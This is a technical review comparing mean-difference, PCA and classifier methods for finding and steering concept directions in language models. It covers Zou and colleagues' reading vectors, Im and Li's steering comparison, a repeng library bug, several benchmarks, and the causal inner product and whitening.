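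Zou and colleagues use matched pairs for what they call functions, such as being honest. They tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, add the same statement after each instruction, and subtract the vectors at the same position in the statement. They then multiply every other difference by −1 so that subtracting the mean doesn't remove the honesty shift. The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions in new examples with over 90% accuracy.

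### Reading truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the usual test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues instead chose the option with the highest score on the reading vector. They also asked the model to rate each option's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high". The ranges in the table cover three sets of stimuli.

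| Llama 2 chat model | Most probable option | Rating in words | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers that contradict their own internal concept of truth. But the reading template includes a question about truthfulness, which the usual test lacks. Asking the models for a rating in words, without using internal vectors, produces more than half of the average improvement. The reading vector adds another 10 to 14 points on average, and most of that gain comes from the smallest model.

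### Four kinds of evidence

Accuracy shows only that a direction is correlated with a concept, so Zou and colleagues recommend three more tests. Manipulation means adding or subtracting the direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Termination means removing the direction and checking whether performance falls, which tests whether the direction is necessary. Recovery means removing the concept completely, putting back only the direction, and checking whether performance returns, which tests whether the direction is sufficient.

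They compared five directions for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter model, using every test except recovery. In the manipulation test, the model continued 250 unfinished scenarios twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate program then judged which continuation was more positive.

Logistic regression was the most accurate at telling better scenarios from worse ones, but its direction hardly changed the model's text. The difference between the vectors for *Love* and *Hate* detected utility and steered the model well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA and k-means did well on all three tests, and the mean difference did best overall. The mean difference's success in the termination test fits LEACE's theorem about which direction to remove.

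According to the appendix, however, Zou and colleagues ran PCA on the scenario vectors themselves, so this comparison doesn't test PCA on difference vectors.

### Steering with fixed-order differences

Im and Li compared steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusing requests and seeking wealth, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The two texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and ended with different answer letters. Im and Li added each vector at layer 13, at a strength chosen on separate questions, and measured the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. They also subtracted each vector, which should lower this probability. These are the averages over the seven behaviours:

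| Steering vector | Probability after adding | Probability after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 23% |
| First component of the differences | 53% | 42% |
| First component of the vectors themselves | 53% | 45% |
| Classifier direction | 56% | 33% |

The mean difference gave by far the most control, and Im and Li see this as confirmation of their theorem that it is the best constant shift from negative to positive examples. But the theorem is about distances between vectors, not the model's answers, and the comparison puts PCA at a disadvantage in two ways.

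First, their formula takes every difference in the same order, positive minus negative, and they describe PCA as finding the direction in which the differences vary most. That is PCA with mean subtraction, which removes the shift that all the pairs share, whereas Zou and colleagues' alternating signs would have preserved it.

The vectors also differed in length. Im and Li rescaled the principal components to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length. They attribute some of the classifier's weakness to a short vector. Adding either of the two kinds of principal component gave results within half a percentage point of each other for every behaviour, which would make sense if both were too short to change the answers much.

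Length can't be the whole explanation. In a plot for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), the vectors for the two answers overlapped along the principal component of the differences and separated in a nearly perpendicular direction. A longer step along that component would therefore not have helped.

In free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated for each behaviour, the mean difference had the largest effect on four of the seven behaviours and the classifier direction on the other three. But on multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the intended answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points. The falls for refusal and corrigibility are hard to reconcile with the high overall scores, so Im and Li may have used a different strength in this test.

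### A fault in the repeng library

Mean subtraction can also go wrong in practice. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad describes trying to build a steering vector for a single concept with repeng, an open-source library. Every pair had the same first prompt, such as "Tell me about oceans", and a second prompt that named a word from a baseline list. The library's *pca_diff* option returned a direction almost unrelated to oceans.

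If $p$ is the vector for the fixed prompt and $n_i$ is the vector for baseline prompt $i$, with mean $\bar n$, subtracting the mean from the differences gives

$$(p-n_i)-(p-\bar n)=-(n_i-\bar n)$$

The vector $p$ no longer appears, so a prompt about mountains would have produced the same direction. PCA finds only differences among the baseline prompts. This matches bamdad's measurements, in which the cosine between the returned direction and the first component of the baseline prompts alone was 1.000 at every layer, ignoring sign. PCA directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference.

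This result follows from the algebra for any PCA routine that subtracts the mean. bamdad limits the complaint to pairs with a constant first prompt and does not claim that repeng fails in normal use, where both prompts vary. Mean subtraction would still remove the average shift when both prompts vary, but some of the concept can remain if the shift is larger in some pairs than in others. For example, after mean subtraction, the differences (1, 0.2), (3, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (3, −0.2) have a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, so PCA still returns the horizontal concept axis. A faulty procedure can therefore give good directions for some concepts and useless ones for others.

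bamdad also found that repeng could return a different vector each time for the same input, because its PCA routine used an approximate method with random starting values. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Choosing the exact method fixes this.

### A benchmark with 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues tested many more concepts, 500 at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they had 72 passages that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the test passages without the concept were deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense.

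To test steering, the researchers added each direction at 14 strengths while the model answered everyday instructions. Another language model rated how well each answer expressed the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
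| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Zou and colleagues' procedure | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it.

The mean difference did better than both kinds of PCA on both tasks. But the method in the row labelled PCA uses only passages that express the concept, and subtracts their mean. For example, it finds how passages about the Golden Gate Bridge differ from one another, with no information about how they differ from other text.

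Wu and colleagues' version of Zou and colleagues' procedure also leaves out much of the original. It randomly pairs the vectors of individual tokens in the passages, without a template that asks about the concept. Two random tokens differ in grammar, position and topic, and many tokens in a passage about a bridge have little to do with bridges. The variation within each group, $W$, is therefore likely to be much larger than the variation due to the concept. This is a good test of whether random pairs work on ordinary text, but not of the original procedure, which uses a template.

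The mean difference may partly represent which model wrote the text, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the training passages that express each concept and the Gemma model being tested wrote the others. A classifier that only counted words also scored 0.914 for detection in this benchmark, so vocabulary alone can identify the concepts fairly well.

### Matched pairs nearly remove the gap

Henry compared the mean difference with PCA on differences for 17 concepts in six models, or 102 combinations. Each pair consisted of two sentences that differed as little as possible except in the concept. Both methods used the same training pairs, test pairs and layer. Henry did not subtract the mean of the differences before PCA, which is equivalent to running PCA after centring each pair.

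On the same kind of detection score that Wu and colleagues used, the mean difference was ahead by 0.0071 just after the range of layers where a concept's direction takes shape, and by 0.0045 at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart. The advantage was small but appeared in the average for every model. It stayed about the same with 10 to 200 training pairs, so it probably doesn't come from noise in small samples.

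The two directions were usually close, with a median cosine of about 0.99, or an angle of about 7 degrees, as expected when the mean difference is large relative to the disagreement between pairs. The gap in detection averaged 0.003 where the cosine was at least 0.99, 0.025 where it was between 0.90 and 0.99, and 0.139 where it was below 0.90. These averages imply an overall gap of about 0.028, several times what Henry reports. The pattern agrees with the algebra, but its exact size is uncertain.

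A user can check for this problem by computing both directions and measuring the angle between them. If the angle is large, PCA may have found something other than the concept. A small angle does not rule out a confound, because both methods will include any confound that all the pairs share.

The mean difference does not find everything either. In the same 102 combinations, it averaged 0.965 for detection, compared with 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of this gap came from a minority of cases, especially those involving deception, causation, authorisation and the severity of threats.

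### How far pairing and centring explain the disagreement

| Comparison | Pairs | Input to PCA | Result for the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, utility | none | vectors of the scenarios | best overall |
| Im and Li | same question, different answers | differences with their mean subtracted | much better steering |
| Wu and colleagues, Zou's procedure | random tokens | differences with their mean subtracted | 0.230 better at detection |
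| Wu and colleagues, PCA | none | positive examples with their mean subtracted | 0.290 better at detection |
| Henry | minimal edits | differences without mean subtraction | about 0.007 better at detection |

PCA and the mean difference nearly tie in the only comparison that uses both closely matched pairs and PCA without mean subtraction. Im and Li used good pairs, but their formula subtracts the shift those pairs share. With random tokens, the average difference is already close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. Poor pairing is the more likely cause of PCA's low score there. These explanations fit the results, but testing them would require varying both the pairing and the mean subtraction on the same data.

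The choice of models may contribute too. Wu and colleagues used only Gemma 2, which was not among Henry's six models. When Henry split the pairs in half and computed a mean difference from each half, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.760 in the smaller Gemma 2 model, compared with 0.970 in seven other models. A companion study by Henry suggests that Gemma 2 spreads each concept's differences over more dimensions, which would make any single direction harder to estimate. The mean difference still detected concepts well in Wu and colleagues' tests, so a direction doesn't have to be stable to classify text accurately.

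For matched pairs with known labels, the mean difference is the better default. It did at least slightly better on average in all these comparisons, and it doesn't require a choice about centring that a user could get wrong. PCA is useful when nobody knows which member of each pair is which, as with the true and false statements in Burns and colleagues' work, or when one direction isn't enough.

### Concepts with many values

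A concept such as *animal* has many possible values, so it may need more than one direction. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods on six such concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week, in four models. Some of the methods represent a concept as an affine subspace, a flat surface that need not pass through the origin:

$$\{Lq+b\}$$

The columns of $L$ are directions within the surface, $q$ contains the coordinates of a point on it, and $b$ is an offset. To test a subspace, Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from it and mixed each one into the model's internal vector. They checked whether the resulting text mentioned the concept, and whether the texts together covered many animals instead of, say, only mammals.

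In the PCA version, $b$ is the mean of the vectors for examples of the concept, and $L$ comes from those vectors after centring. For the concept of animals, PCA finds how animals differ from one another, and the offset $b$ contains what they have in common. Subtracting the mean does no harm here because the method adds it back.

Affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and much of their advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions. However, the test may disadvantage single directions because they have no offset. If their coordinate comes from the same zero-centred distribution, half the random points lie on the side away from the concept. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in a prompt.

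### Directions that detect but don't steer

How well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers a model. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the linear classifier detected concepts almost exactly as well as the mean difference, but its steering score was less than half as high. In the same benchmark, using labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

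Zou and colleagues found a similar result for truthfulness. Adding a reading vector to the 7-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 31.0% to 34.1%, although a reading vector could identify the correct option more than half the time. The comparison is inexact because the two vectors came from different templates and stimuli. A stronger method runs each input twice, once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one, then adds the difference between the resulting vectors. This raised accuracy to 47.9%, but it needs more than three times as much computation because it calculates a new difference for every input.

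Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a more extreme case in a small Gemma 2 model. They asked it questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier and the mean difference each separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the mean difference should have made the model treat a question as being about something unreal, but it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

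The choice of pairs may partly explain the result. Their mean difference separates invented names from real ones, but the researchers wanted to change whether the model refuses or answers. Contrasting refused and answered questions about invented places would be closer to that aim. The result also limits EleutherAI's argument for the mean difference, which assumes that the model extracts the labelled property with a linear function.

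Galeone and colleagues built another direction from words that typically begin a refusal. It was almost perpendicular to the mean difference, with a cosine of −0.06. They also built a detection direction from words that begin cautious answers. Turning this direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction made the model refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of questions about plausible-sounding inventions. It wrongly refused 1.8% (one in 55) of questions about real things.

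For a simpler behaviour, one direction could both detect and steer. The same model normally puts code markers around JSON data. A direction built from the opening symbols of answers with and without the markers could tell the two kinds of answer apart, and adding it removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect. But a direction built from the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of answer was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. A small cosine between separately built detection and steering directions therefore doesn't mean that a behaviour is hard to steer.

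## Word pairs in the output vocabulary and the choice of inner product

A language model has a fixed vector for every word it can output (strictly, every token). To predict the next word, the model turns the text so far into a context vector $\lambda$ and takes its dot product with the output vector $\gamma(y)$ of each candidate word $y$:

$$P(y\mid\text{text})\propto\exp\big(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

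For any two words, it follows that

$$\log\frac{P(\textit{queen})}{P(\textit{king})}=\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\textit{queen})-\gamma(\textit{king})\big)$$

The dot product of a context vector with the difference between two words' vectors in the output vocabulary is exactly the log odds of one word over the other. As in word2vec, computing the difference vector doesn't require choosing a sentence.

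### Counterfactual pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used such pairs to define what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction. Their counterfactual pairs are defining pairs in the strict sense that the two outputs differ in only one concept. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. The choice between English and French is separable from gender, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations, but it is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

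A concept $W$ has an output direction $\gamma_W$ if the difference vectors of all its word pairs are positive multiples of $\gamma_W$. The input direction $\lambda_W$ comes from pairs of texts, such as *He is the monarch of England* and *She is the monarch of England*. Switching from the first text to the second should change the odds of a female word but not the odds of anything separable from gender. If the differences between the paired texts' context vectors are all positive multiples of one vector, that vector is $\lambda_W$.

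Park and colleagues proved that the output direction measures a concept and the input direction steers it. Adding $\lambda_W$ to a context vector should make *queen* more likely relative to *king* without making *roi* more likely relative to *king*, so for every concept $Z$ separable from $W$,

$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W>0,\qquad \lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z=0$$

Suppose the output direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Adding (1, 0) to a context vector raises the log odds of both female words and French words by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on language. A direction that correctly measures a concept can therefore be the wrong one for steering it, which may partly explain why detection and steering scores disagree so often.

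### Which pairs line up in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, gender, translations between four languages, and common words paired with rarer synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the difference vectors of the word pairs without using PCA. They then left out one pair at a time, projected its difference onto the average of the others, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs.

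In 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between things and their parts, such as *bus* and *seats*. This is a dictionary relation, and in Fournier and colleagues' test of word2vec, the differences between paired words were least parallel for relations of this type.

However, random pairs are an easy baseline to beat. Shuffled-pair controls in word2vec suggest that the differences between mismatched countries and capitals might align almost as well as those between real pairs. The test therefore supports a shared direction for each concept, but it doesn't show that matching the words correctly matters.

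Tokenization also limits the choice of pairs. LLaMA-2 splits *princess* into *prin* and *cess*, so it has no output vector for the whole word. The French word *est* is a token, but the same token begins *estuary* and *estrogen*, which adds noise to its vector. Only 11 gender pairs and four pairs of pronouns and possessives were usable.

### Length and angle depend on the coordinates

Cosines and principal components depend on how one measures length and angle, and training a language model doesn't settle this. Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every output vector by $A$, and multiply every context vector by $A^{-\top}$ (the inverse of its transpose). The dot products stay the same:

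$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)=\lambda\cdot\gamma$$

Every prediction is therefore unchanged. But if $A$ triples the second entry, the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8.

The first principal component can change too, even though the two versions of the model would produce the same text. With the differences (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (2, 1) and (2, −1), tripling the second entry of each switches the component from the horizontal axis to the vertical one, as in the earlier example.

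The mean difference is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. It changes from $m$ to $Am$, as the word vectors do, so its dot product with any context vector stays the same, but its cosines with other directions still depend on the coordinates.

### A few coordinates dominate contextual embeddings

Uneven coordinate scales are a practical problem in contextual embeddings. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine between two vectors into a contribution from each coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$. In two layers of the language model XLNet, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens.

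A large but constant coordinate would push all cosines towards 1 without affecting which words are most similar. To check for this, they removed the one or three most dominant coordinates and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain. For the language models, these results are from the final layer:

| Model | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
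|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| BERT | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| XLNet | 2.8% | 2.4% |

In XLNet, cosine similarity depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity were closely related to a token's position and to punctuation. Setting them to zero changed the models' predictions less than their contribution to cosine similarity would suggest. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate before comparing vectors, as Lucy and colleagues did for their semantic axes.

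The problem persists in some newer models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models of this kind one or two principal components can explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. Values in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, and explaining as much variance takes hundreds of components. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) says the largest values are concentrated at one token position and are nearly the same for every input. It also mentions that researchers avoided the usual outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by changing the optimiser used to train it.

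### Whitening by the vocabulary covariance

An inner product generalises the dot product to $\gamma_W^\top M\gamma_Z$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues proposed choosing $M$ so that every two separable concepts are perpendicular, meaning that their inner product is zero. They call this a causal inner product. If the inner product is causal, $M\gamma_W$ meets both conditions for the input direction, so $\lambda_W=M\gamma_W$.

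To find $M$, they assumed that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a woman. If $V$ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors, the covariance of the two scores is

$$\lambda_W^\top V\lambda_Z=\gamma_W^\top MVM\gamma_Z$$

With $M=V^{-1}$, the product $MVM$ is also $V^{-1}$. Uncorrelated scores and perpendicular directions are then the same condition, and the inner product is

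$$\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\gamma_W^\top V^{-1}\gamma_Z$$

Other matrices can also satisfy the assumptions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge having no principle for choosing among them. Using $V^{-1}$ amounts to giving every concept's score the same variance over the vocabulary.

This inner product equals the ordinary dot product of the output vectors after each is multiplied by $V^{-1/2}$. The operation is called whitening because it gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. The inner product doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, since changing $\gamma$ to $A\gamma$ changes $V$ to $AVA^\top$, and $A$ cancels from the formula.

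In the example with four differences, suppose the vocabulary has variances of 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, with no correlation. Whitening doubles the vertical entries, to ±1 and ±2. Tripling the vertical coordinates before whitening raises their variance to 2.25, so whitening divides them by 1.5 and again gives ±1 and ±2. PCA returns the horizontal axis in both cases, with 62% of the variance.

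*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) uses the same operation to prepare embeddings for WEAT, which depends on cosines. The paper whitens with the covariance of the embeddings themselves.

### How good is the evidence for whitening?

In LLaMA-2, the directions for most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product also did fairly well, but under it the direction from common to rare words overlapped with those of many separable concepts. The whitening in the causal inner product greatly reduced that overlap. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not.

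The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It mainly criticizes a follow-up study of categories in Gemma-2B, but the argument applies here too. Under the same whitening, the post found similar geometry for joy and sadness, for nonsense categories filled with random objects, and for untrained output vectors. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so values near zero are weak evidence that whitening captures meaning.

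The larger values are more informative, but some may come from shared words. Even if the whitened vectors for *accept*, *accepts* and *accepted* were perpendicular and equally long, the differences *accepts* minus *accept* and *accepted* minus *accept* would have a cosine of 0.5. Verb concepts that share many verbs would therefore look related whatever their meaning.

Park and colleagues also used $V^{-1}\gamma_W$ to steer LLaMA-2. They used ChatGPT to write 15 prompts, such as *Long live the*, that LLaMA-2 would continue with *king*. Adding the gender direction raised the odds of *queen* over *king* but not of *King* over *king*. At the highest strength, *queen* was the most likely word after *Long live the*, and *king* was no longer in the top five.

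The researchers added $\alpha\lambda_W$ to the final context vector, which shifts the log odds by $\alpha\lambda_W\cdot(\gamma(\textit{queen})-\gamma(\textit{king}))$ whatever the text, so the 15 beginnings aren't 15 separate tests of the odds. The result confirms that the output vectors have the intended geometry, but it doesn't test how earlier layers use gender.

### SAND and pairs of whole texts

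Pairs of single words can be ambiguous. *King* and *queen* differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Some concepts have no suitable word pairs. Falsehood, for example, is a property of whole sentences such as *The earth is flat*, not of single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also notes that counterfactual pairs don't naturally extend to features such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

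Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replaced word pairs with pairs of prompts. Their method, SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences), takes the difference $d_i$ between a model's internal vectors for the two prompts in each pair and rescales it to length 1. It assumes that the rescaled differences $x$ scatter around the concept direction $\mu$ with a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot x)$, where $\kappa$ measures how tightly they cluster. The maximum likelihood estimate of $\mu$ is then the direction of the sum of the rescaled differences.

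SAND can measure length in the usual way or after whitening. Because whitening multiplies output vectors by $V^{-1/2}$, it multiplies context vectors by $V^{1/2}$, which leaves their dot products unchanged. Converted back to the original coordinates, the whitened estimate is

$$\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\|V^{1/2}d_i\|}$$

The SAND direction is a weighted sum of the original differences, so whitening only changes how much each pair counts. If all the differences had the same length under the chosen measure, SAND would give exactly the mean difference. In LLaMA-2, both versions of SAND were close to the mean difference and much further from PCA. Nguyen and Leng attribute the similarity of the two versions to the fairly even variances in LLaMA-2's vocabulary.

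SAND scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA than Zou and colleagues' PCA procedure, but the comparison did not include the mean difference without rescaling. The gain could therefore come from averaging alone or from averaging combined with rescaling.

Nguyen and Leng also repeated the steering test with Park and colleagues' word pairs. SAND moved LLaMA-2 towards *queen* and towards capital letters as intended, while PCA moved it the opposite way. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so reversing these two directions might have fixed them. In the third case, PCA's French-to-Spanish direction moved the model towards capital letters. A wrong sign doesn't explain this, because the direction should have had no effect on capitalisation, and reversing it would have moved the model towards lower case.

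### Concepts in low-variance directions

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (May 2026), Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat the same method without whitening in 50.3% of cases. When they kept the variances but replaced the directions of $V$ with random ones, whitening won in 51.0% of cases, so the particular directions of $V$ gave no measurable advantage.

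They then examined where concept directions lie relative to $V$. For each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, they gave each model the paired words in isolation and averaged the differences between their final-layer vectors to get a direction. They ordered the eigenvectors of $V$ from highest to lowest variance and added up the share of each direction's squared length that lay along them. On average, the top eigenvectors needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length covered 92.6% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 75.8% for a random direction.

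The main score is the area between this cumulative curve and a diagonal line. It is positive if a direction lies mostly along high-variance eigenvectors and negative if it lies mostly along low-variance ones. The average score for concept directions in activations was negative in all 17 models. But random directions also score below zero, because they spread evenly over all the eigenvectors while a few eigenvectors account for much of the variance. Concept directions were further toward the low-variance end than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMoE.

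The same contrasts had the opposite tendency in the output vocabulary. Acharya and colleagues averaged the differences between paired output vectors and compared the scores with those of 1,000 differences between random tokens:

| Model | Concepts in activations | Concepts in output vocabulary | Random output pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | +0.103 | −0.124 |
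| Gemma-2-2b | −0.389 | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | +0.056 | −0.071 |

The gap between concept pairs and random pairs in the output vocabulary was statistically significant in all four models ($p<10^{-4}$), so the positive scores don't come from simply subtracting one output vector from another. However, the random tokens include rare words and fragments, while the concept pairs consist mostly of common words. Dividing the concept words into two groups at random would test whether using common words is enough to explain the gap.

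Park and colleagues' formula gives one explanation for the contrast between the two spaces. The input direction is $V^{-1}\gamma_W$, which divides the output direction's component along each principal axis by the vocabulary's variance along that axis. If the variances are 4 and 1, the output direction (1, 1) becomes the input direction (0.25, 1). The high-variance axis then accounts for 6% of the squared length, down from half.

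Subtraction could also push the activation directions towards low variance by cancelling whatever the paired words share. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features and linear classifiers, which don't subtract pairs. Both also had negative scores, but the classifiers' average in Qwen2.5-3B was −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions. The autoencoder features, with average scores down to −0.276 in the larger Gemma model, are better evidence against this explanation.

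The title's claim about syntax has more limited support. In six of eight models, a classifier identified parts of speech more accurately from the 10% of eigenvectors with the highest variance than from the 10% with the lowest, but by at most 5.2 percentage points. The other two models, both Qwen 2.5, showed the reverse.

### What subtraction cancels

Acharya and colleagues warn that methods limited to the top principal components may miss concepts. They measured variance in the output vocabulary, so their result doesn't establish that concepts have low variance among activations. But if a concept accounts for little of the variation in activations, PCA on the raw vectors is unlikely to return it as the first component.

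Pairing reduces this risk because subtraction removes what the two vectors have in common. If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ across each group of words and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two members of a pair, the variance of its differences is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose a coordinate for the token's position has a variance of 100, while a concept shifts the vectors by 2 along another axis. In the raw vectors, the concept contributes a variance of only 1, so the first principal component is position. If the positions of the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of their difference is only 2. The concept's mean square in the pair differences is 4, so PCA on those differences without mean subtraction returns the concept first.

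If the correlation were 0.97, the position differences would have a variance of 6, and PCA would again return position. Using minimal sentence pairs and reading both at the same token keeps this correlation high. Standardising the coordinates before subtraction also helps when one of them still responds differently to the two words.
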